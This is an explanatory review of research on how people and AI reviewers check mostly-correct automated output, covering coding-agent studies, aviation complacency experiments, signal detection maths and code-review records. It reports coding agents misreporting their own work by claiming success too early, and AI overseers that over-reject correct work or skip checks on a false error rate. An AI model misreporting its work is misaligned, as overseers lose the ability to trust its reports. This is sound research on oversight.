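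Developers also treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. All six silent defects passed the supplied checks. Several of the developers recognised that relying on tests is only as good as the tests themselves, and the agent often writes those too. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests are no longer independent evidence, because users now have to check whether the tests capture what they wanted. For example, an agent that interprets the task as ignoring refunds may well write a test that expects $40.

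A third habit is skimming. One developer looks over every method signature (the line that gives a function's name and inputs) before submitting code. This can expose a function that shouldn't be there, but not an error within a function's body, such as a mistaken <=.

The last shortcut is to trust the agent on work the developer doesn't know how to judge. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but admitted that he was no judge of Go. Another developer felt safer when two agents gave similar answers. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but Schwartz's three models had all missed the same terms.

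Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to having more code than anyone could review in full. The developers didn't apply them everywhere. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on. Dividing their attention this way is roughly consistent with the search formula, as long as the developers are right about which code matters.

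Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, also observed careful review when they watched 13 experienced developers use agents on tasks of their own choosing. Nine, all working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code, but they monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour sceptically. The sessions lasted 45 minutes and researchers were watching, which may have made the developers more careful. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how many defects the developers missed, and Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that careful readers can miss many.

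### From short tasks to real projects

We know that participants missed 43 defects only because the defects were planted. Records of real work can't show how many defects developers miss. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which something went wrong between developer and agent. In 23% of the episodes the agent had misreported its own work, often by claiming success too early, and in 18% it had written faulty code. But an episode counted only if the developer objected to it in the conversation, so a defect that the developer approved without noticing would not be included. The episodes became less frequent over time, and faulty code made up a smaller share of them. This could be because the agents improved or because developers noticed fewer problems.

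The experiment can't show how often real agents make silent errors, because the researchers set that rate at a third of the tasks. The 61% miss rate also can't be used as the share of such errors that end up in working software. A developer on a real project may know the code well and have colleagues who review it, and customers complain about errors such as missing refunds. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were 19 to 35 years old, mostly intermediate programmers, and faced no consequences if an error removed a gym class from a list.

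In other ways the experiment was easier than real work. Participants had one short function to examine and a brief that stated every requirement. They knew that the supplied checks were incomplete, and they got feedback on their first three solutions during the session, whereas a developer may not learn about a silent defect for months. Real sessions can also leave much more code to read. In 41% of the almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote virtually all of the code that developers kept.

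The experiment also didn't test how reviewers decide where to look, which is the decision they find hardest with long drafts. Participants could read the whole function in a few minutes, and nobody asked them which parts they considered important. The results therefore can't show how many silent defects are in steps that reviewers consider routine. They do suggest that getting reviewers to look at a step isn't enough, since participants missed many of these defects after looking.

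*Hedwig* (2026) includes a survey of 21 people, nearly all of them programmers with at least eight years' experience. Their most common concern about coding agents, shared by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review. But 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones, so at least three people held both views.

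## How people monitor automation that is usually right

Dissanayake and colleagues took the concept of complacency from research on pilots and control-room operators, who supervised mostly reliable machines decades before coding agents existed. Reviewers are complacent when they check less than the system's actual error rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation bias* means relying on the system's advice, or on the lack of a warning, instead of examining the evidence oneself.

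Suppose the clinic's vaccine refrigerator has an alarm that also names the likely fault. A technician who stops reading the thermometer because the alarm has always worked may be complacent. If the refrigerator then warms up and the technician does nothing because the alarm is silent, that is an omission error. If someone leaves the door open, the alarm wrongly names the compressor, and the technician replaces it, that is a commission error. Complacency affects how people check, whereas automation bias affects what they decide, so either can occur without the other. For example, a technician might read the thermometer, see that it contradicts the alarm, and still believe the alarm.

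### Watching for failures while flying

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

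After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

The main comparison was between steady and changing reliability, and some people in the steady group had automation that was consistently poor. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that people relax because a system is good. The monitoring-only result suggests that people neglected the automation because they had other tasks.

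In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of people directing their attention away from what the machine is handling. They found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also found automation bias in teams, so adding a second reviewer may not remove it.

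### Counting the readings people checked

A missed failure doesn't show whether someone failed to look or looked and didn't notice. To distinguish the two, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) worked out in advance which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis an automated aid might give, then recorded which of those readings people opened. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of the participants in that study accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had also checked too little. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than people who hadn't.

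Manzey and colleagues used the same method with 56 engineering students, who supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to find the cause and order a repair while doing two other small tasks. Forty-two had an aid that offered a diagnosis, and the other 14 worked without one. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, so the computer could log every check. Verifying a diagnosis took two readings for a simple fault, three or four for a harder one, and two readings plus two test adjustments to the system for the hardest. The experimenters warned the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

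While the aid was right 18 times in a row, the students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and this share didn't fall as they got used to the aid. They did open fewer readings that were useful but not strictly necessary. They had learned what they could safely skip, which is good evidence that selective checking doesn't always go wrong.

They had advantages that reviewers of AI drafts usually lack, though. They had spent several hours learning the system, passed a test on it, and had only nine possible malfunctions to consider. They checked a little less when checking took more work, opening 97.6% of what they needed for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. For the hardest faults, students whose aid would carry out the repair for them tended to take the readings but skip the test adjustments. Code reviewers may likewise be tempted to read a function without running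 it on a new input, since reading is less work.

### Looking without noticing

The aid gave a wrong diagnosis on the nineteenth fault, and 18 of the 42 students who used it accepted that diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed that fault. Manzey and colleagues then ran an experiment with 88 students, all of whom had an aid that carried out repairs. Across the two experiments, more than half of the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

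| | 42 students | 88 students |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Of these, had skipped a necessary check | 7 | 6 |
| Of these, had made every necessary check | 11 | 5 |

In the smaller experiment, students who noticed the mistake had slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while students who missed it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. In the larger experiment, as soon as a student had decided, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been. Of the five students who had made every necessary check and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, only one could report the contradictory readings correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the diagnosis implied, but it had been much lower.

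Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Those three students may instead have filled in a hazy memory from the diagnosis they had just accepted, but the unchanged viewing times in the smaller experiment support the view that people weren't paying attention. If so, a record that a reviewer opened every file is weak evidence that they reviewed the work. Similarly, some participants in the coding experiment produced output that exposed a defect and then misread it.

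### What one failure teaches

Half of the 88 students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final one of the session, which was wrong. The table shows how many students accepted that final diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

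Seeing the aid fail early cut students' error rate from about 20% to under 5%. These students also checked more of the necessary readings, 97.4% compared with 92.0% among students who had not seen an early failure. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it got diagnoses right, but they kept checking almost everything.

This differs from the coding experiment, where the benefit of a visible failure seemed to vanish after one success. The numbers in both studies are small, so the difference may be due to chance. But the participants also saw different kinds of failure. The students learned that the aid could be wrong while appearing to work normally, whereas the programmers saw code fail its checks and may have learned that bad code fails visibly.

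A long run of correct diagnoses did no obvious harm either. Five students were caught out after 20 correct diagnoses, and six after only 5. If complacency builds up with every correct diagnosis, more students should have been caught out after the longer run.

Experiencing a failure can also make people more careful about only that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and only told the others that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarm afterwards and made fewer omission errors, but they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses and made just as many commission errors. By analogy, someone who catches a model inventing a citation might start checking citations but still not check the arithmetic. Anyone who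 plants errors to keep reviewers alert would therefore have to plant different kinds.

Other laboratories have found that people can do worse with wrong advice than with no advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. Correct advice helped, but pilots given wrong advice did worse than those without an aid, often because they followed the advice even when it conflicted with what they could feel of the aircraft's movements.

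How often this happens is much less certain. In four experiments on the same kind of task from the Berlin laboratory where Manzey works, 20%, 21%, 43% and 75% of people accepted the first wrong diagnosis they were given. Researchers also disagree on whether a more capable aid makes the problem worse. Two studies that Manzey and colleagues cite found that it does, and a third found that people with the most automated aid checked its diagnoses more. In their own smaller experiment, 43%, 50% and 36% of people accepted the wrong diagnosis as the aid took over more of the work, which is no clear trend.

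### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Even careful reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In visual search tasks such as baggage screening, people miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. Wolfe and colleagues described this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005. It may occur because searchers give up sooner or want stronger evidence before they report a target.

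The effect of wanting stronger evidence can be worked out with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell good from bad from how readily they object. Suppose each step gives the reviewer an impression x of how wrong it looks. For correct steps x averages 0, for wrong steps it averages d, and in both cases it varies around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer objects whenever x is above a threshold k. If a share q of the steps are wrong, a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, then the threshold with the lowest average cost is

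k = d/2 + (1/d) ln[(1 − q)F / (qM)].

If d = 2 and the two mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is 1 when half the steps are wrong, and the reviewer misses 16% of the errors. When only 2% of the steps are wrong, the best threshold rises to 2.95 and the reviewer misses 83% of the errors, despite being just as able to tell right from wrong. Missed errors still fall from 8% of all steps to 1.7%, because far fewer steps are wrong.

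This is a reason to expect reviewers to miss errors in steps that are seldom wrong, even when they look at them. A person who has read fifty unit conversions without finding a mistake will probably need strong evidence to conclude that the next one is wrong. However, finding objects in pictures is very different from finding errors in derivations, so the effect may not carry over. The students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row did no worse than those who had seen five, although the experiments on visual search use far longer runs.

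By the same formula, a high threshold is a mistake when a miss is harmful enough relative to a false alarm. If a miss does 49 times as much harm, this exactly offsets the rarity of errors, and the best threshold is 1 again. A reviewer who misses 83% of errors under those conditions is objecting far too rarely.

### When light checking is the right choice

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki raised a related objection to the research on complacency. Someone with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even an ideal monitor will miss some failures. Before calling people complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would check each instrument and show that real people check less often.

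The flight simulation doesn't meet this standard because its main result is how many failures people detected, not how often they looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates an ideal monitoring rate for a similar simulation and applies it to data from earlier work. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently overall, but they became more efficient with time, which is hard to explain if they were growing complacent.

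That verdict depends on the model behind it. In the sampling model, the ideal way to monitor is the same however reliable the automation is, so a person who looks less often at a more reliable system would be making a mistake. Under the search formula in the first section, the same person would be behaving sensibly, because the formula assigns less time to whatever is less likely to be wrong.

Counting the necessary readings comes closer to what Moray and Inagaki asked for, since it compares people's checks with a list drawn up beforehand. The list defines a complete check, but it can't be used to judge whether a complete check is worth the time. A student with two other tasks to do, and an aid that has been right 18 times, might reasonably skip one reading in fifteen. The 11 students who opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis are harder to defend, because they made the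 effort to check and didn't benefit from it.

### An AI reviewer that was told the wrong error rate

An experimenter who sets how much time each check and each missed error takes up can calculate exactly how much checking is best. Lijo did this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs that another model had drafted. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. In its prompt, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong.

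When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it mostly checked as much as these time values justified. At 2% it usually checked nothing, and from 10% upwards it always checked every line. Lijo then gave it 40 briefs, 12 of them with a wrong figure, and told it that the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%. Compared with when it knew the true rate, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief, with none for 29 of the briefs, and it let through nine briefs with a wrong figure (22.5%) instead of none. Using the prompt's time values, it saved 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of damage per brief.

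By Moray and Inagaki's standard, this reviewer was hardly complacent. If 3% of briefs are wrong, leaving a brief unchecked loses 18 minutes on average, less than the 27 minutes a full check takes. The reviewer acted sensibly on a false belief, so urging it to be more careful would not address the cause. Lijo tried a similar approach, telling it to treat the stated track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

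The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed the error, so errors escaped only when it had looked at no such line. By contrast, over half of the engineering students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had seen the contradictory readings. The reviewer's task was also easier, since it only had to compare two printed numbers, whereas the students had to work out what a gas flow implied.

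When Lijo allowed the reviewer only one lookup, it chose the incorrect figure to check 32% of the time, about twice as often as a random choice would have. Some of the planted errors were easier to spot because they looked odd. The reviewer most often caught figures copied from another company, because the same number then appeared twice in the brief.

Lijo tested no people and only one model, whose instructions stated the costs. There were too few defective briefs at the lowest error rates to show whether AI reviewers have a low-prevalence effect of their own.

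### AI overseers that rejected correct work

An AI reviewer can also become too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the models could always see a customer review that exposed the problem. The experimenters varied the trace, an account of the steps the recommending model had supposedly taken. When a recommendation was wrong, the most elaborate trace included a claimed double-check of the requirement it broke.

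The models caught between 99% and 100% of the wrong recommendations whatever the trace contained, including such a claim. They also rejected 39% of the correct ones with no trace and 60% with the most detailed traces. In signal detection terms, they could tell correct recommendations from wrong ones about as well as without a trace, but they rejected recommendations more readily.

Much of this came from how Chen and colleagues presented the evidence. The customer reviews in these trials didn't include restaurant names, and about 60% of the models' stated reasons for rejecting correct work were that the reviews couldn't be matched to restaurants. Adding the names eliminated that reason and reduced false rejections. Even with the names, three of the models rejected more correct work as the traces became more detailed. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, showed no clear change.

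Rejecting good work is harmful too. Chen and colleagues calculate that, without the names, adding a detailed trace would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. But the models were given all the evidence for a small task, so the experiment doesn't show how a trace affects an overseer who has to decide which parts of a long draft to open. A trace could still lead such an overseer away from a hidden error.

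### People who review generative AI

Few comparable counts exist for people who review AI drafts. The logs from *Looks Fine to Me* come closest, but they cover only single short functions.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on earlier research to argue that the problem gets worse with use. An agent that keeps asking for permission produces "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over time, they argue, people who hand work to agents also lose the skills they need to judge it. This is a position paper that reports no new experiment and relies partly on developers' own accounts.

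Manzey and colleagues' smaller experiment gives some reason to doubt that these skills fade quickly. When the researchers took the aid away at the end, the students diagnosed faults as accurately as at the start, and faster. The only sign of decline was that students whose aid had carried out the repairs became slightly worse at keeping the capsule's oxygen at a safe level by hand, while the others improved. But the students had used the aid for only two hours, and Mitchell and colleagues are concerned about people who rely on agents for much longer.

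## What code reviewers look at and where bugs later appear

Programmers reviewed one another's work long before coding agents existed, and their tools keep a record of what reviewers wrote about each file. These records cover hundreds of thousands of reviews on real projects, outside experiments. They show which files reviewers commented on and which ones someone later had to fix, but they can't reveal defects that nobody has found. People wrote the code in the older records, so the results may not apply exactly to code written by an agent.

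### Pull requests and what comments measure

A *pull request* is a set of changes that a developer proposes to a program, in one file or dozens. Reviewers see the changed lines file by file and comment on them. The developer answers or revises, a reviewer approves, and someone merges the changes into the shared program. Yang, Gao and colleagues describe this process in *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey of research published from 2013 to 2025. They cite evidence that unreviewed changes are twice as likely as reviewed ones to introduce a defect. Some of that difference may be because careful developers are more likely to ask for reviews.

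Researchers usually can't see what a reviewer read, so they count comments. This is a rough measure, because most reviewing leaves no comments. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that only 12% had a review comment from a person. A file without comments may be correct, or the reviewer may have read it and said nothing, or nobody may have opened it.

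Comments are also seldom about errors. Spadini, Aniche and colleagues sorted 600 comments on test files by topic in *When Testing Meets Code Review* (2018). About 35% suggested improvements such as clearer names, 32% asked for explanations, and only 9% were about defects. The number of comments on a file is therefore a poor guide to how many errors the reviewer missed, although a file with few comments has probably had less attention than one with many.

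### Test code

Many files in a pull request contain tests, which run part of the program on a chosen input and check the result. Customers never use this code, so a reviewer in a hurry might well treat it as routine.

Spadini and colleagues first asked whether test files have fewer defects than production files, which make up the program itself. In three large projects (Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt), they ranked nine file attributes by how well each predicted a later defect. Churn, the amount of recent change to the file, ranked first with a score of 0.753 on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether the file was a test ranked last with 0.085. They concluded that the type of file has no association with defects and that reviewers should review test files as carefully as production files.

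The ranking supports this less firmly than it seems. Spadini and colleagues rebalanced the data before scoring the attributes, so that defective and sound files were equally common. If half the files in such a set were tests, defect rates of 33% for one kind of file and 67% for the other would also give a score of about 0.085. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a real difference or show which kind of file is more often defective.

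The evidence that tests get fewer comments is more direct. The table shows the share of files that received at least one comment in two studies. Spadini and colleagues studied three projects that used the review tool Gerrit, and *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers six projects on GitHub. Both teams left out reviews with no comments.

| | Production files | Test files |
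|---|---|---|
| Gerrit, both kinds in one review | 43.4% | 28.7% |
| Gerrit, one kind only | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| GitHub, both kinds in one review | 35.9% | 26.7% |
| GitHub, one kind only | 39.3% | 38.1% |

These studies report their results as odds, which are easy to mistake for probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On Gerrit, the odds of being discussed were 43.4/56.6, or 0.77, for a production file reviewed alongside tests and 28.7/71.3, or 0.40, for a test file. The odds were 1.9 times as high for production files, but the probability was only 1.5 times as high. Spadini and colleagues treat the ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities when they write that test files are "almost 2 times less likely" to be discussed.

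When reviewers had only tests to review, they commented on them about as often as on production code. They commented on tests less often only when production code was there too, much as people in the flight simulation neglected the automation only when they had other tasks. So reviewers seem to neglect tests because they run out of time or patience after dealing with the production code, not because they think tests are unworthy of comment.

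The balance was somewhat more even on GitHub, with an odds ratio of 1.54, but projects differed widely. TensorFlow's reviewers treated the two kinds of file about equally. In VSCode, the odds of a comment were nearly three times as high for production files.

### What changed when tests ran automatically

GitHub Actions, a service introduced in 2019, can automatically run a project's tests and other checks on every pull request. Sun and colleagues compared the 12 months before and after each of the six projects adopted it. Across all six, they found no clear change in how reviewers divided their comments (p = 0.54). They then excluded VSCode, where only 236 of 24,796 comments were about tests. Among the other five, the odds ratio in favour of production code rose by about 39% at adoption (p = 0.007) and showed no further trend.

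A result that appears only after an outlier is removed deserves some suspicion, even when there is a good reason to remove the outlier. Separate analyses of the projects give the result here some support. In Pandas and Spark, the share of changed test files that received a comment clearly dropped. In VSCode, Flink and TensorFlow, the typical share was at or near zero both before and after, so it could hardly fall.

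Fewer comments need not mean worse reviewing, since a reviewer has no need to point out a crashing test that an automatic check already reports. In a sample of 770 comments on tests, half from before adoption and half from after, the number concerning defects fell from roughly 28 to 14, but the overall mix of topics didn't change significantly. Sun and colleagues suspect that reviewers have come to trust tests that pass. That trust would be misplaced if the test itself is wrong.

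### How a wrong test hides other errors

A wrong test is itself an error, and it can also hide errors in the code it is supposed to check. Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah, in *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code*, found reports of faulty tests in 211 of 448 projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source programs. They classified 443 of these reports. In 97% of them, the test failed although the program was correct, which wastes time but gets someone's attention. The other 15 reports described silent defects, in which the test passed, or could have passed, when it should have failed.

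In ten of the 15 cases, the fault was in the test's assertions. Six tests lacked an assertion they needed, and four checked the wrong thing. One test was supposed to check each file in a list, but its loop's stopping condition used the variable i instead of j. Since the test passed, the loop can't have run even once, so the test checked none of the files. In two cases, the test failed as soon as developers corrected it, because the program had a bug that the faulty test had missed.

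Silent defects are probably far more common than 3% of faulty tests, since people rarely report a test that passes. Baral and Offutt (2019), in *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, avoided this problem by running tests on programs with known faults. A test exposes a fault only if four things happen:

1. The test runs the faulty line.
2. The line produces a wrong value.
3. The wrong value gets into the program's output.
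4. The assertion looks at that part of the output.

Baral and Offutt call a test *blind* when it triggers a failure but doesn't check the part of the output that is wrong. For example, if a program prints the name "Anita Borgg" instead of "Anita Borg", a test that checks only the first name will pass. In a preliminary study, 28 of the 93 tests that triggered a failure (30%) were blind. In later studies, which included tests by students, the figure ranged from 39% to 95%. In the preliminary study, full-time testers had 9 blind tests out of 17 and undergraduates had 4 out of 30, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

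The search formula shows why reviewers are likely to underrate the importance of reading tests. When they see that the refund code has passed its tests, they lower p, their estimate of the chance that the code is wrong, perhaps so far that they don't read it. If the test can't detect an error in the refund code, the loss L from leaving the test unread includes the harm from that error. Reviewers who count only the harm the test file can do by itself will set L much too low.

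One of the 12 developers Spadini and colleagues interviewed would have liked to start each review with the tests, but didn't because they were usually poor and tended to check what the author had implemented instead of what the author should have. Tests written by a coding agent that has misunderstood its task have the same weakness.

### Files at the end of the list

Review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, which has little to do with importance. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers began with the first file on the list in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in order. Reviewers may be tired by the end. In the Java pull requests, later files received fewer comments, even after Fregnan and colleagues controlled for the size of the change and whether the file was a test.

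Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment with 106 people, most of them software developers, to find out whether reviewers also miss more defects in later files. Each participant reviewed a change to five files of 44 to 63 lines, without being told that the first and last files each contained a planted defect. For about half of the participants, they renamed the files so that the two defective ones swapped places.

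One defect was in a function that sets a customer's discount. Its documentation says membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other was a missing "break" in a list of shipping rates. Without it, the code applied the British rate and then the default rate as well.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
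|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

For the wrong discount, the odds of detection fell from 34/22 to 18/32, a drop of 64%. The probability fell by 25 percentage points, or about 41% of its original value. For the missing "break", the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.35). Position may have mattered less for this defect because all the other entries in the list had a "break", so the omission was visible without reading the documentation, but this is a guess based on only two defects.

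Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Nearly three quarters said a file's position hadn't affected whether they found the wrong discount. If they were mistaken, asking reviewers which parts they neglected won't reliably identify those parts.

### Do later files have more bugs?

A *latent bug* is a defect that passes review and is found and fixed later. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for latent bugs in 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 projects. They found one in 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth.

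These figures are probably too high. They would mean that review misses a bug in more than half of all files, wherever the files are on the list, which is hard to believe of mature, popular projects. The likely reason is how Rahman and colleagues identified the bugs. For each file, they found the next pull request that changed it. They marked the file as having had a latent bug at the earlier review if a commit (a saved set of changes) in that request altered the file and had a message containing a word such as "bug", "fix", "error" or "crash".

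This procedure also picks up fixes for bugs that predate the earlier review, and changes needed only because the requirements changed. The percentages leave out files that nobody changed again. They therefore measure how often a file's next change looks like a bug fix, which can be high even if few files had a bug that the reviewer should have caught.

Because the base rate is so high, a rise of 4.8 points could reflect a large effect of position on review or none. Suppose that half of all follow-up changes look like fixes for reasons unrelated to the earlier review. The measured rate is then t + (1 − t)/2, where t is the share of files with a bug that the review missed. A measured rate of 56.7% implies that t is 13%, and 61.5% implies 23%, so the share of files with missed bugs would have risen by about 10 points. But if t is 13% at every position and the share of unrelated fixes rises from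 50% to 55.5%, the measured rate also rises from 56.7% to 61.5%, even though position has no effect on review.

Unrelated fixes could easily vary with position, because alphabetical order separates different kinds of file and only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth position. The size of a pull request had a much stronger association with the measured bug rate, which oddly fell from over 60% for two or three files to 35% for ten, then rose to over 59% for more than 20. Position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation between files. Rahman and colleagues call the association with position modest and don't claim that the order of files causes bugs. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues is much better evidence that position matters, because it randomized which file came last.

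Rahman and colleagues cite that experiment but report that bugs in the first file were 64% "more likely" to be detected. The actual figures are 69% for the wrong discount and 21% for the missing "break".

The records provide better evidence of how reviewers spread their comments. Each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file would receive a comment. At that rate, if a file in a two-file request has a 40% chance of a comment, the same file in a 12-file request has about a 21% chance. Agents can produce large changes with little effort, so their users may often review requests in which each file is less likely to receive a comment.

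### Files that draw comments and still need fixing

Rahman and colleagues found that files they marked as having a latent bug had 12% higher odds of having received a comment, or 17% after allowing for the size of the pull request. This is the opposite of what we would expect if neglect were the main reason that bugs escape, since files with comments should then need fewer fixes later.

Comments may still be useful. A long, complicated change gives reviewers more to comment on and has more places for bugs. Several of the same studies suggest that this happens, and that reviewers focus at least roughly on the riskier code. Spadini and colleagues found that churn was the best predictor of defects, files with more added lines drew more comments in the Java projects, and Sun and colleagues found that heavy changes to production code attract a reviewer's first comment.

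Koopman's rule leads to the same pattern even with an ideal reviewer. The places that most deserve checking can still be the most likely to contain an error after the review, as in the search of the four squares of sea.

Fregnan and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how much neglect contributes to missed defects. When the file with the wrong discount came last, 64% of participants missed the defect. When it came first, reviewers were fresh and had it on screen the longest, but 39% still missed it. So about three fifths of the misses in the last file would probably have happened in the first file as well. Moving a file up the list can prevent some of the rest, but reviewers who look at a defect and don't recognise it need a different kind of help.

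### Lines that an automated review doesn't mention

Many teams now have an AI model review a code change before or alongside a person. The model's comments could free the person to look elsewhere, or draw them to the lines the model has already covered. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who did 72 reviews of short programs with planted issues. Most of the issues were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were functional bugs.

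In a third of the reviews, the developers worked without help. In another third, they began with a GPT-4 review that they could edit, cut or extend. In the remaining third, they began with a review that named every planted issue. The experimenters wrote that review themselves but said it was generated automatically.

| Starting point | Planted issues found (median) | Problems reported per review (average) | Distinct lines commented on, all reviews |
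|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| Review naming every planted issue | 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the planted issues on average. If a developer finds half the issues alone, and GPT-4 finds issues independently of the developer, the two together should find about 71%. But developers who started from GPT-4's review found no more of the planted issues than those who had no help. They reported more problems overall, but most of the extra ones were minor.

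Tufano and colleagues think the automated review held people's attention on the lines it named, which fits the finding that its readers commented on a narrower range of lines. But GPT-4 may instead have mostly found the issues that people find anyway, in which case its review would have added little even for a reader who then checked everything else carefully. Holding the automated review back until the person has finished would help only if the review was narrowing their attention. The experiment was also small, and its estimate is compatible with GPT-4's review halving or doubling the odds of finding an issue.

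Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that the 42% is now mainly of historical interest. How people used the complete review may be more relevant to current tools. They kept nearly everything in it, saved no time and were no more confident. But that review named every planted issue, leaving none for people to miss, so this part of the experiment can't show whether a very good automated review makes people stop searching. Testing that would require a review that names, say, 95% of the issues but omits a serious one.

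An existing comment about one bug doesn't always make reviewers overlook other kinds. Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and others, who showed reviewers such a comment and expected this effect but didn't find it. When the comment pointed out a kind of bug that developers don't usually look for, it reminded reviewers to check for more bugs of that kind. A single comment from a colleague may well work differently from a full automated review, which can seem to cover everything.

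### Code labelled as AI-written

A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote certain lines might read them more carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the experimenters labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

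Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label made little difference for very short passages, but it added about 5 seconds (33%) to the time spent on a six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line one. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole passage. Some of the extra time may therefore be due to the prompt or the highlighting rather than the supposed author.

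The length of participants' eye movements didn't change. Short movements usually indicate close reading and long ones skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. Several participants nevertheless believed they had been more thorough. The files contained planted faults, but the experimenters didn't record who found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

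Twelve of the 32 people also said they judged the labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be right and looked mainly for poor style or inconsistency, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. The more trusting reviewers would be more likely to miss a discount that starts at the wrong membership level, even after looking at the line for longer.

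Fourteen participants used the prompt, and some repeatedly checked the code against it. This can reveal code that doesn't do what the user asked for, but not a requirement the user forgot to include.

A label on AI-written code can direct reviewers' attention only if it sets some lines apart. In many *SWE-chat* sessions, an agent wrote virtually all of the code that the developer kept, so almost every line would have the label and reviewers would need another way to decide where to spend extra time.

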